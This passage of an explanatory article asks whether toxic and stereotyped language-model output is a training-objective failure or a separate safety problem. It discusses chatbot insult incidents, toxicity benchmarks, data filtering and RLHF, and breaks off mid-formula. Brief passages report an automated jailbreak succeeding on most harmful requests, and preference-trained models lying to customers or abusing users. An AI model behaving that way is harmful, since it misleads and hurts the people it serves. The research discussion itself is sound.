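# Harmful and stereotyped output from language models: a failure of the training objective or a separate safety problem?

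## What the dispute is about

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a person gives it. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Most of what they write is harmless, but some is abusive or dangerous, and some relies on stereotypes about groups of people. Researchers disagree about what sort of problem this is. Supporters of the objective view think the models have learned the wrong goal, because developers train them to predict web text and then to win human approval, and neither amounts to behaving well. They think the remedy is a better goal. Supporters of the separate-treatment view think such output needs its own rules, tests and safeguards, however well developers choose the goal.

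Two cases from 2026 involving Yuanbao, a chatbot from the Chinese technology company Tencent, give an idea of the range of harmful output. In January a user reported that when he asked Yuanbao to refine a website's code, it called him annoying, accused him of wasting other people's time and told him to get lost, according to Li (2026), in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*. He said he had used no prohibited or sensitive language, and the insults came twice within two hours, as The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported. After checking its logs, Tencent confirmed that he had not provoked the reply and that no employee had typed it. The company called it a "low-probability anomaly" and promised to investigate. Tencent apologised again in February after a man in Xi'an asked for a festive New Year image and, after several rounds of changes, the greeting turned into an obscenity about his mother,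 according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026).

The word "anomaly" means the reply was rare but doesn't explain its cause. One industry analyst speculated that the training data was contaminated and that the rude language came from programmers' notes.

In the other case no single answer need offend anyone. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six leading models the opening of a story in which an animal says that it must go somewhere, and had them continue it in up to three sentences. They varied the animal and the place and collected 23,800 stories. The animal was a "she" in 2.2% of them and a "he" in 40.6%; in the rest the model wrote "it" or avoided pronouns. People who had earlier completed nearly the same line made the animal feminine 13.4% of the time and masculine 39.8%. (Those people were readers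 of a data-journalism outlet, and their story always went to a river. In the models' river stories the shares are 2.8% and 31.6%, so on a like-for-like comparison the models wrote fewer masculine animals than people did, and far fewer feminine ones.)

There is nothing wrong with a single story about a male bear. If there is a problem, it lies in the proportions, and the right proportions aren't obvious, given that the human figures are lopsided too. The cause is also unclear. Finkley and her co-authors suspect the later stages of training, partly because two models from the same developer differed so much. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine, while GPT-4o made 40.2% masculine. But they cannot rule out the data from the first stage. Walsh told reporters that her team can "only poke at them from the outside", according to Digital Trends' *Study finds AI-generated animal stories rarely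 have a female lead*.

Harmful content is text that is abusive, hateful or dangerous, which a reader can judge from one answer and its context. Stereotyped output is text that treats people according to generalisations about their group, either in one answer or as a pattern across many. Misuse is harm that occurs because a person deliberately asks a system for it, as when someone has a model write hate speech in bulk. Yuanbao's user received much the same kind of text but wanted working code, so that case was not misuse.

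### Two stages of training

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce the error. After enough rounds of this on web-scale text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly, and plausibility is all that the procedure rewards. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) describes the result. The original GPT-3 often responded to a factual question by repeating it or producing variations on it. Given the title of a manual for making anthrax at home, a model with only pretraining will probably write the manual, and may get it right if the instructions were in its training text. It is also liable to produce hate speech.

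Preference training comes later, and makes the model more likely to give answers that people or graders prefer. (Developers usually also train the model on sample requests with suitable answers, so that it follows an instruction instead of continuing it.) In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect prompts that might draw out bad behaviour, sample several answers to each, and have people compare the answers. They use these comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer by how well people would be likely to rate it. Then they train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Millière grants that this makes models much less likely to misbehave in regular use, though it consistently fails against users who set out to defeat it.

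*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that human feedback reflects the particular people who give it. An answer that matches their preferences may still be false or unsafe.

### The objective view

*Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 DeepMind paper by Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, develops a version of the objective view in detail. Its central term is misspecification, a gap between what a system's designer intended and what the data, reward or training process actually implements. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the general problem of getting the behaviour one wants from intent alignment, the property of a system that tries to do what a specified person or organisation wants. An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes, because it only has to try. They take this idea from the researcher Paul Christiano, and add that nobody knows how to express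 "trying" mathematically and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions. Christiano worries that people will come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive", in a passage Casper quotes in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*.

Kenton and colleagues say misspecification can enter in three places, one of which is the data. To make a pretraining example, developers cut a sentence before its last word, use the beginning as the input and treat the last word as the correct answer. An insult on a web forum therefore counts during training as the correct continuation of the text before it. GPT-3's developers tried to improve their web text by filtering it with a classifier that scored its similarity to a curated collection, but that collection also showed signs of bias. Kenton and colleagues also foresaw a loop in which text from language models is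 published on the web and then becomes training data for later models.

The training process can also be at fault when nothing is wrong with the data. The main example comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. One standard algorithm converges on behaviour that ignores the possibility of human interruption and another does not, so a designer who picks the wrong algorithm gets the wrong behaviour. Similarly, if a question-answering system's answers affect the world, training may reward it for self-fulfilling predictions.

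A system may also face situations unlike anything in training, which researchers call outside the training distribution. The designer may never have considered what the system should do in them. When someone asked GPT-3 which colorless green ideas sleep furiously, it answered as though the question made sense. Adding examples of suitable replies to the prompt helped with some nonsense questions but failed with many others.

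Kenton and colleagues attribute the offensive and discriminatory output of existing models to the data. This output includes overt abuse and patterns that show up only in the statistics, such as a model implying more often that a doctor is male than female. They argue that web datasets contain many biases, that models learn to reproduce those datasets, and that the offensive output appears even when no user is acting maliciously. This explanation seems plausible, but the paper reports no experiment that isolates the data as the cause.

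The objective view also comes close to being true by definition if "specification" covers the data, the reward, the algorithm and every situation the designer failed to foresee, because nearly any unwanted output then counts as misspecification. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) makes a narrower claim that could turn out false. It attributes the fault to the pretraining objective itself, which rewards imitating internet text, including text that people would rather a model did not imitate. The results it lists first are insults, profanities and threats. If this is right, a different pretraining objective should produce fewer of them.

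Kenton and colleagues consider only unintended, direct harms caused by a fault of the designers. They set aside several other problems as complementary, including malicious use, uneven performance across languages and dialects, and disputes over what ideal output would be. In those disputes, they see a possible tension between removing bias from a model's language and letting it talk to people the way those people talk. They add that efforts to make output more ethical embody value judgments, which could be mistaken, or illegitimate if made without a proper process.

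### The case for separate treatment

The case for treating harmful output as a separate safety problem is strongest on the matters that Kenton and colleagues left out. Suppose developers achieved intent alignment, so that a model reliably tried to do what its user wanted. A user who wanted a convincing scam email would then get a more convincing one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) similarly argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their subject is future systems with general intelligence, so the argument applies only loosely to insults and scam emails. They also think that alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

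A defender of the objective view can reply that a model aligned with the developer, or with society, will turn the scammer down. But then somebody has to say what the developer or society wants in the hard cases. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, describes three norms that developers commonly train for (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and notes that they conflict. A refusal is unhelpful to the person who asked, and withholding dangerous knowledge can be dishonest. On his account, a harmless model should refuse requests that create a risk of harm, whether or not the user intends any. "Do what people want" does not settle how large that risk must be to justify refusing a chemistry student, and an answer to that question looks very much like a content rule.

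A developer could write the rule and then train the model on it, which would make the rule part of the objective. Those who favor separate treatment have two further arguments. The first is that training may not hold up under attack, which is Millière's criticism of current methods. The second is that some failures can be detected only with a test designed to find them. One story about a male bear would not raise suspicion, and Finkley and colleagues found the pattern by looking for it and counting. The training objective may still be at fault, but these arguments show that a better one would leave work to do.

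### Three questions

Google's response to an earlier incident shows how easily the issues get mixed together. A student was using its chatbot Gemini for homework when it told the student to die. The company said that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one violated its policies, and that it had taken action to prevent similar outputs, according to Hindustan Times' *Google's AI chatbot Gemini verbally abuses student, tells him ‘Please die’*. In two sentences, the statement covers how the models behave, a rule and a remedy. It helps to ask separately what causes the output, where a remedy works, and which field or team should be responsible for the problem.

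The cause of harmful output does not determine the remedy, so one can consistently blame the training objective and still favor separate safeguards. Take the Yuanbao insult, and suppose the analyst guessed right that the rude language came from programmers' notes in the training data. The cause would then be the objective, in Kenton and colleagues' broad sense. Tencent could remove the notes and train the model again. It could also put a content classifier (a separate model that labels text as allowed or disallowed) between the chatbot and the user to block insults. The classifier's effectiveness would not depend on anyone knowing where the insult came from.

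In the animal stories, by contrast, a measure against stereotypes may be part of the cause. Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use gender-neutral language as a guardrail against known bias, and that the guardrail helps to erase feminine characters. A content classifier that checks one answer at a time would not help, because no single story is disallowed. Finkley and colleagues instead propose training methods that spread genders more evenly across characters.

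The question of who should handle harmful output is partly practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, groups harms by the remedies they share. For misuse, the company tests whether a model is capable of causing harm and, if it is, adds security and deployment safeguards. For misalignment, it starts with good oversight. For mistakes, where there is no adversary, the paper recommends ordinary safety engineering such as testing. It would probably class an unprovoked insult as a mistake, while Kenton and colleagues would probably attribute it to misspecified data. The two labels are compatible because the first is based on who can fix the insult and the second on where it came from.

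### Two objectives under one name

When people say models misbehave because they have "the wrong objective," they usually mean the pretraining objective. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), for instance, traces biased and offensive text to the difference between predicting web text and following instructions helpfully and safely. But a finished chatbot has also gone through preference training, which teaches it to win approval, and that objective can fail in different ways. A model that learns to predict web text could learn to insult people because people on the web do. Preference training could teach it to go along with whatever the user seems to want, or to call every animal "it" because raters found that safe.

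A single abusive answer often fits both explanations. Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University gave ChatGPT transcripts of real quarrels over parking spaces and asked it to take part turn by turn. Its replies grew more hostile and ended in personal insults and explicit threats, as Ta Nea's *Λίγα με το ChatGPT γιατί ξέρει ποιος είσαι και πού... μένεις* (2026) reported. Tantucci sees a structural conflict between behaving safely and imitating human conversation realistically. He may be right, but the researchers had asked the model to join a quarrel, and a model that had learned to please its user would also have turned hostile. Dan McIntyre, who co-wrote an earlier study of ChatGPT and impoliteness, doubts that it would produce such language outside these tightly defined conditions.

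Separating the explanations requires changing one stage of training and leaving the other alone. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this for pretraining, comparing five alternative objectives on three tasks. They found that using human preferences from the start satisfied those preferences much better than ordinary pretraining with feedback added afterwards. This suggests that what a model learns from web text is hard to train away later. It is weaker evidence about what approval adds by itself, because the improved pretraining also relied on scores from a reward model. Measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, which Finkley and colleagues could not do for the animal stories because they tested only finished models.

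## How learning from web text produces toxic and stereotyped output

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a single word, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability near 1 has a loss near zero, and one that gave it almost no chance has a large loss. (Models really predict tokens, but whole words make the examples easier to follow.)

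The same opening can continue in several ways, so what counts is the average. Let $p(w)$ be the share of cases in which the word $w$ comes next in the training text, and let $q(w)$ be the probability that the model gives it. The average loss is then

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_w p(w)\ln q(w) = -\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w) + \sum_w p(w)\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

The first sum on the far right depends only on the text, so training cannot change it. The other sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative and equals zero only when $q(w) = p(w)$ for every word. So the loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in its data. Real models only approximate these frequencies, because most passages occur once and the model has to generalise from similar ones.

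In a hypothetical training text, a sentence about a nurse continues with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies has a loss of 0.105 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) when "she" comes next and 2.303 when "he" does. Its average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. A model that gives the two words even odds has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, every time. Because training reduces average loss, it would move a model that started at even odds towards giving "she" a 90% probability.

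Training also penalises exaggeration, because the loss is lowest when the model's stereotype is exactly as strong as the one in the text. A model that gave "she" a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 0.470, and one that was certain of "she" would have an infinite loss the first time "he" came up.

Decoding, the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities, can make the skew worse. Most chatbots have a setting called temperature, $T$. Decoding raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, and "she" ends up with 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. If the training text had a hundred men in every thousand nurses, a model at temperature 0.5 would write about twelve, and one that always took the most likely word would write none.

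Another common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely words, up to the point where their combined probability reaches a chosen share. If the share is 85%, "she" reaches it alone and "he" is excluded. Sampling from all the words at a temperature of 1 restores the 90%, so this part of the skew can be removed without retraining. The same settings can also help, since a low temperature makes abuse even less likely where it is already an unlikely continuation.

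### Resnik's argument that bias is unavoidable

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) argues that harmful bias follows inevitably from this design. Resnik compares three true statements about nurses. A nurse is a healthcare worker, which is part of what the word means. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true now and is an acceptable basis for guessing who is a nurse. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. That also happens to be true, but it would be wrong for someone at a party to assume on that basis that a woman in a dress, rather than a man in a suit, was a nurse, even though the statistics support the guess.

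The loss treats all these statements alike. If "she" and "hospital" appear near "nurse" equally often, it penalizes errors on either word equally. Resnik adds that a model must capture some of the hidden structure that produced human text to predict it so well, and people's prejudices are part of that structure. Models also learn indirect associations between words that never appear together but both appear with a third word. Developers therefore can't find and remove a prejudice by searching the text for offending word pairs.

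(Resnik also offers a formula for harmful bias, based on how much a model's output would change if one took away the information it ought not to use, such as gender. As printed, the formula takes the inverse of that change, so a model that ignored gender completely would get an infinite score. This looks like a slip, and his argument doesn't depend on it.)

Resnik claims that later training cannot solve the problem. Human feedback replaces the biases of very many writers with those of far fewer raters. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. And RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, because without it the model may produce gibberish that scores well. That penalty preserves the model's prejudices along with everything else it has learned. Resnik thinks every current method of reducing bias has the same limitation, and compares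 them all to squeezing a balloon.

He is right about the loss. It depends only on frequencies, and no frequency shows whether a generalisation is fair to use.

A trained model may still learn the difference between a definition and a passing fact. Web text contains sentences like "my brother is a nurse", and it contains people complaining that strangers assume nurses are women. To predict these passages well, a model has to treat a nurse's gender as something that varies and represent people's objections to the assumption. By contrast, hardly any text describes a nurse who has nothing to do with healthcare. The frequencies in web text therefore reflect this difference, as well as people's views about fairness. Resnik grants that a model can describe such differences when asked, but says it may still rely on the stereotype everywhere else. That seems correct, and it leaves the narrower claim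 that pretraining doesn't push a model to act on the distinction even where it has learned it.

Later training can move a model away from the patterns in web text because it uses a different objective, one that includes people's judgments. The penalty for moving away from the pretrained model discourages such changes but doesn't rule them out. Moving the nurse example from 90% to even odds adds about 0.51 nats of KL divergence at that one word (0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1)), and a large enough reward for balance would outweigh it. Whether developers can find and reward the right changes across millions of contexts is a practical question. Resnik's evidence on this point consists of past failures, such as the finding by Hofmann and colleagues that human feedback hid a model's racial stereotypes without removing them. These failures are a good reason for pessimism, but they can't show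 that the problem is insoluble in principle.

Resnik concedes much of this. He says he has no proof that pretrained models fail to encode the distinctions, and that it was surprisingly hard to find systematic studies of harm to actual people. He also assumes pretraining on a huge and essentially unselected sample of human text, so his argument doesn't cover developers who select or label the text. Experiments that change pretraining are therefore relevant to his claim as well as to the objective view.

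### How often pretrained models turn toxic

The best-known early measurement is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected about 100,000 sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored them with Perspective API. This commercial classifier estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The collection had 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. The researchers cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5. Five models then wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long.

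GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones. The other models' rates ranged from 82% to 90% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 60% on harmless ones. CTRL had the lowest rates when writing in the style of Wikipedia.

"At least once in 25 attempts" is a strict standard. If every harmless prompt were equally risky, a figure of 50% would require only about 3% of the continuations to be toxic. The models are also several generations old and had no preference training, so the figures describe older, raw pretrained models rather than today's chatbots. The prompts are still in use. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a test of 500 of the toxic ones on four open models.

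Text generated without a prompt allows a rough check on the claim that models match their data. GPT-2 wrote toxic text at least once in 25 attempts 33% of the time, or about 1.6% per attempt. Gehman and colleagues scored GPT-2's training text and found 4.3% of the documents toxic. (At least 40,000 of the documents came from links posted to The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from links posted to WhiteRights, which it had banned.) *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a figure of 16%, or about 0.7% per attempt, for a model trained on C4, a cleaner web corpus in which 0.6% of documents are toxic. The comparison is loose because it sets whole documents against snippets of 20 tokens, but the model trained on the more toxic corpus wrote toxic text more often, and both models' rates were of the same order as those in their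 training text.

A correlation between two models could have other causes. Gehman and colleagues also continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web documents and, separately, on toxic ones, starting from the same model each time. Without a prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts was toxic fell from 33% to 9% after training on the non-toxic documents and rose to 93% after training on the toxic ones. This is close to the kind of experiment missing from Kenton and colleagues' paper.

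Even after the extra training on non-toxic text, GPT-2 still produced toxic output at least once for 59% of toxic prompts and 23% of harmless ones. This may be partly because abusive passages on the web tend to stay abusive, and a model that matches web text will continue them the same way. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs hardly helped GPT-2 either, lowering its rate for harmless prompts from 48% to 43%.

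### Filtering the training text

Gehman's group could only add clean text to the training of a model that had already been trained on toxic text. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models from scratch. They scored the documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective API, deleted those above a threshold and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. They did this at three thresholds, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

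On harmless prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% for the ordinary model to 28%, 20% and 17% as the filter became stricter. On toxic prompts, it fell from 87% to 63%, 56% and 41%. Since the training procedure stayed the same, removing the documents must account for most of the change. This supports the objective view in Kenton and colleagues' broad sense. It gives less support to the narrower claim that the prediction objective itself is at fault, because all these models had that objective.

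The same experiment also supports separate safeguards. Welbl and colleagues left the ordinary model unchanged and used another classifier to check its output, allowing up to four attempts to produce something acceptable. This lowered the figures to 5% on harmless prompts and 31% on toxic ones, both below what the strictest training filter achieved. Using both filters together lowered them to 1% and 8%. All the scores come from Perspective API, so a classifier with the same blind spots would look more effective than it is.

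Strict filtering hurt the model's performance. Trained on the 22% of documents that remained, it predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The larger increase is unsurprising because the model had seen almost no text like the most toxic documents.

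Filtering also raised the model's loss more for some groups than for others. The ordinary model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for female actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss under the ordinary model and the largest increase after filtering. Filtering also widened an existing gap between dialects. The ordinary model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African-American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English, probably because only 0.07% of C4 is in African-American English.

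The likely reason is the classifier. Perspective API is more likely to label a tweet toxic if it is in African-American English, so a filter built on it removes harmless text in that dialect along with the abuse. It also reacts to words for minorities. Among the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". When Welbl and colleagues showed people the texts with the highest scores, the raters judged most of those from the heavily detoxified models to be harmless. They also found similar amounts of toxicity in continuations of tweets in the two dialects, where the automatic scores had shown more for African-American English. (That comparison used only 100 texts per group.)

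Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern without changing the pretraining data. They detoxified a version of GPT-2 in four ways, including further training on non-toxic comments and methods that steer the model away from toxic words as it writes. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on non-toxic tweets. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. With another, the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 before detoxification to almost 400 at the strongest setting. At that setting, the model is close to useless to someone who writes in African-American English, who would have to switch to White-aligned English to get a sensible answer.

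Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. Labellers are often unfamiliar with African-American English and misread it as abusive. Abusers often target minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the words with abuse, much as a language model learns to associate "she" with "nurse". Better labels should reduce the error, and both groups of researchers recommend improving them, though Xu and colleagues warn that careful labelling costs more.

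Training loss is a poor measure of the damage that filtering a model's output can do. Welbl and colleagues prove that rejecting some of a model's samples can raise the loss per token by at most $-\frac{1}{n}\ln\epsilon$, where $n$ is the length of the document in tokens and $\epsilon$ is the smallest share of samples that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts at least 1% of samples and the document is 100 tokens long, the increase is at most 0.046 nats. This limit holds even for a filter that treats any mention of a female actor as toxic, so a developer monitoring the loss could miss that a whole subject has disappeared from the output.

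Toxicity filtering does not remove stereotypes such as the association of nurses with women. "The nurse said she was tired" is not toxic, so no toxicity filter would delete it. Welbl and colleagues say their definition of toxicity leaves out biases that show only across many samples. Deleting toxic text therefore addresses only part of the problem of harmful content, and if the classifier is biased, it can make a model's treatment of minorities worse.

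More recent assessments of filtering are favourable but cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists difficulties including high costs, filtering errors, cultural bias and the many languages of the web. It adds that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers share filters for material that none of them benefits from having in its data, such as child sexual abuse imagery and instructions for biological weapons. Such material is easier to filter than rudeness or dialect because almost nobody disputes what should be removed.

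Some developers combine filtering with separate safety work. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual and other unsuitable material from the pretraining text. They then trained a second model from the same starting point on safety data alone, and combined what it had learned with the abilities of the main model.

### Labelling and rewriting

Deleting a document also removes whatever else the model could have learned from it. In the comparison of pretraining objectives discussed earlier, Korbak and colleagues got their best overall results by keeping the bad text and labelling it, a method called conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the training data, and each sentence gets a "good" marker in front of it if it scores well enough and a "bad" marker if it doesn't. The model trains on all of this text with the ordinary loss,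 so it learns what tends to follow each marker. When someone uses the model, the program puts the "good" marker at the start of the input.

Korbak's group tried this on small models with 124 million parameters. They sampled 4,096 texts from each model and averaged the classifier's estimates of the probability that a text was toxic. The average was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, a thirteenfold drop. Adding the feedback only after pretraining did much worse, even with 1.6 billion tokens of further training. However, *Aligning language models with human preferences* reports that another objective, which directly lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences, resisted prompts designed to draw out toxic text better than conditional training did.

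This result weakens the claim that imitation is the whole fault, because conditional training still rewards imitation. It keeps the same loss formula and adds a marker to the training text. Output generated after the "good" marker reflects the text that followed that marker in training, where insults are rare. The improvement comes from the information in the markers, which a classifier supplies based on somebody's rules about what counts as toxic. Supporters of the objective view can call this a better objective, while supporters of separate treatment can call it a content rule applied early, and both descriptions seem accurate.

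Pretraining on labelled text also partly answers Resnik, because it separates acceptable from unacceptable patterns as far as the labels do. A toxicity classifier would mark sentences about male and female nurses equally "good", so the 90% skew would remain. Changing it would require different labels, made by someone who had decided which generalisations a model may use.

The thirteenfold figure may also overstate the benefit, because Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity with the same classifier that had labelled the training data. The score therefore partly reflects how well the model learned to match that classifier's labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a similar method on models with about a billion parameters, adding a sentence at the start of each text to label it toxic or non-toxic. The average toxicity score of the model's output,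 on a scale of 100, fell from 41 to 19 on ToxiGen, a collection of texts about 13 demographic groups, but only from 31 to 30 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The method differs in detail from Korbak's, which labels every sentence, but the gap between these two results suggests that testing on a single set of prompts can be misleading.

Another option is to rewrite harmful text instead of labelling it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for turning a harmful passage into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school child. The conversation has to keep the original ideas, but the parent rephrases the harmful parts and explains why they are sensitive, and every statement has to be safe when read out of context. The training data would then pair facts about a racist movement, for example, with a reason not to repeat its slogans. Rewriting depends on judging which ideas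 are troubling, so it could go wrong in the same way as a classifier that mistakes a dialect for abuse.

Work from 2026 suggests that safety text seen during pretraining has effects that last through later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes models that received 500 million tokens of either ordinary web text or safety text at the end of pretraining, followed by identical later training. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, erosion of safe behaviour measured 11.8 in the models given web text and 7.2 in those given safety text. On another set, the figures were 51.2 and 35.7. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, in standard use, models benefited from getting safety material early, either from the start or a fifth of the way through. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the usual mix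 produced better-behaved models, apparently without any need to filter the rest. These studies concern dangerous requests and the general conduct of AI systems, so they are only indirect evidence about insults and weaker evidence about stereotypes.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues deliberately added toxic text to the training data of a series of models with about a billion parameters each. They kept the amount of text from C4 fixed and raised the share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

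Li and colleagues reason that a model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so the concepts have to share dimensions. They define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap (the absolute cosine) between its direction in the model's internal space and the direction of any other concept. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others, and became less so as they added examples of it. A model trained on very little abusive text might similarly store toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so that suppressing toxicity would damage those concepts too.

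As expected, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose, up to 20%. The share also made a difference when the researchers tried to correct the models. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (0 to 100) and loss on ordinary web text for models trained with no 4chan data and with 10%. Lower is better for both measures. Fine-tuning here means training on sample answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as it generates text.

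| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

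The DPO results are the most striking. Preference training with DPO barely improved the clean model but cut the toxicity of the model trained with 4chan data by more than two thirds. The 4chan data improved the fine-tuning result by only about two points. Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity, but it raised the loss so much that the model must have become noticeably worse at ordinary text. The benefit of adding 4chan data began to shrink beyond about 10 to 15%.

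Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using only a model's internal activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, for the model with the most 4chan data. This is the kind of evidence Resnik asks for, because it does not come from questioning the model. But it concerns toxicity, and a model can represent toxicity well without representing which generalisations about nurses are fair to use.

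The DPO result is harder to reconcile with Resnik's view that later training has only marginal effects, because training on 4chan data made the unwanted behaviour easier to suppress. He could reply that the behaviour was suppressed rather than removed, and Li and colleagues cite work showing that DPO bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output and leaves it in place. They also attacked the models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time whatever the training data. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the one with 4chan data, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be chance.

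The paper's claim to "give a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data is too strong for a study of billion-parameter models that used one source of abuse and one classifier to score the results. Li and colleagues themselves say that practitioners would have to find the right share of toxic data by experiment. No one appears to have repeated the study on a much larger model. The nearest result from 2026, in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, is that sufficiently large models tolerate irrelevant and junk text well and can even learn from it. A large model might therefore not lose much general ability by training on 4chan, but that result concerns performance. It is still unknown whether preference training would then clean up the model's language as well as it did at a billion parameters.

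## What training on human approval adds and removes

Preference training cut the toxicity of Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained model by more than two thirds. In other experiments, similar training made models more likely to write abuse on request, lie to a customer or encourage a drug habit. Whether the training reduces or increases harmful output depends on how people score the answers.

### From comparisons to a new model

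In RLHF, the reward model learns to give each answer a score, $r$, that predicts people's choices between answers. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores and choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by half a point wins 62% of comparisons, and one that leads by a full point wins 73%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The reward model's loss on a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's choice. Pretraining applies the same kind of loss to words.

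Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(y|x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ the probability under the model in training. The procedure tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and the weight $\beta$ sets its price. This is the penalty that, according to Resnik, preserves a pretrained model's prejudices. (The starting model has usually had some training on sample answers already, so it is one step removed from the raw pretrained model.)

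The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

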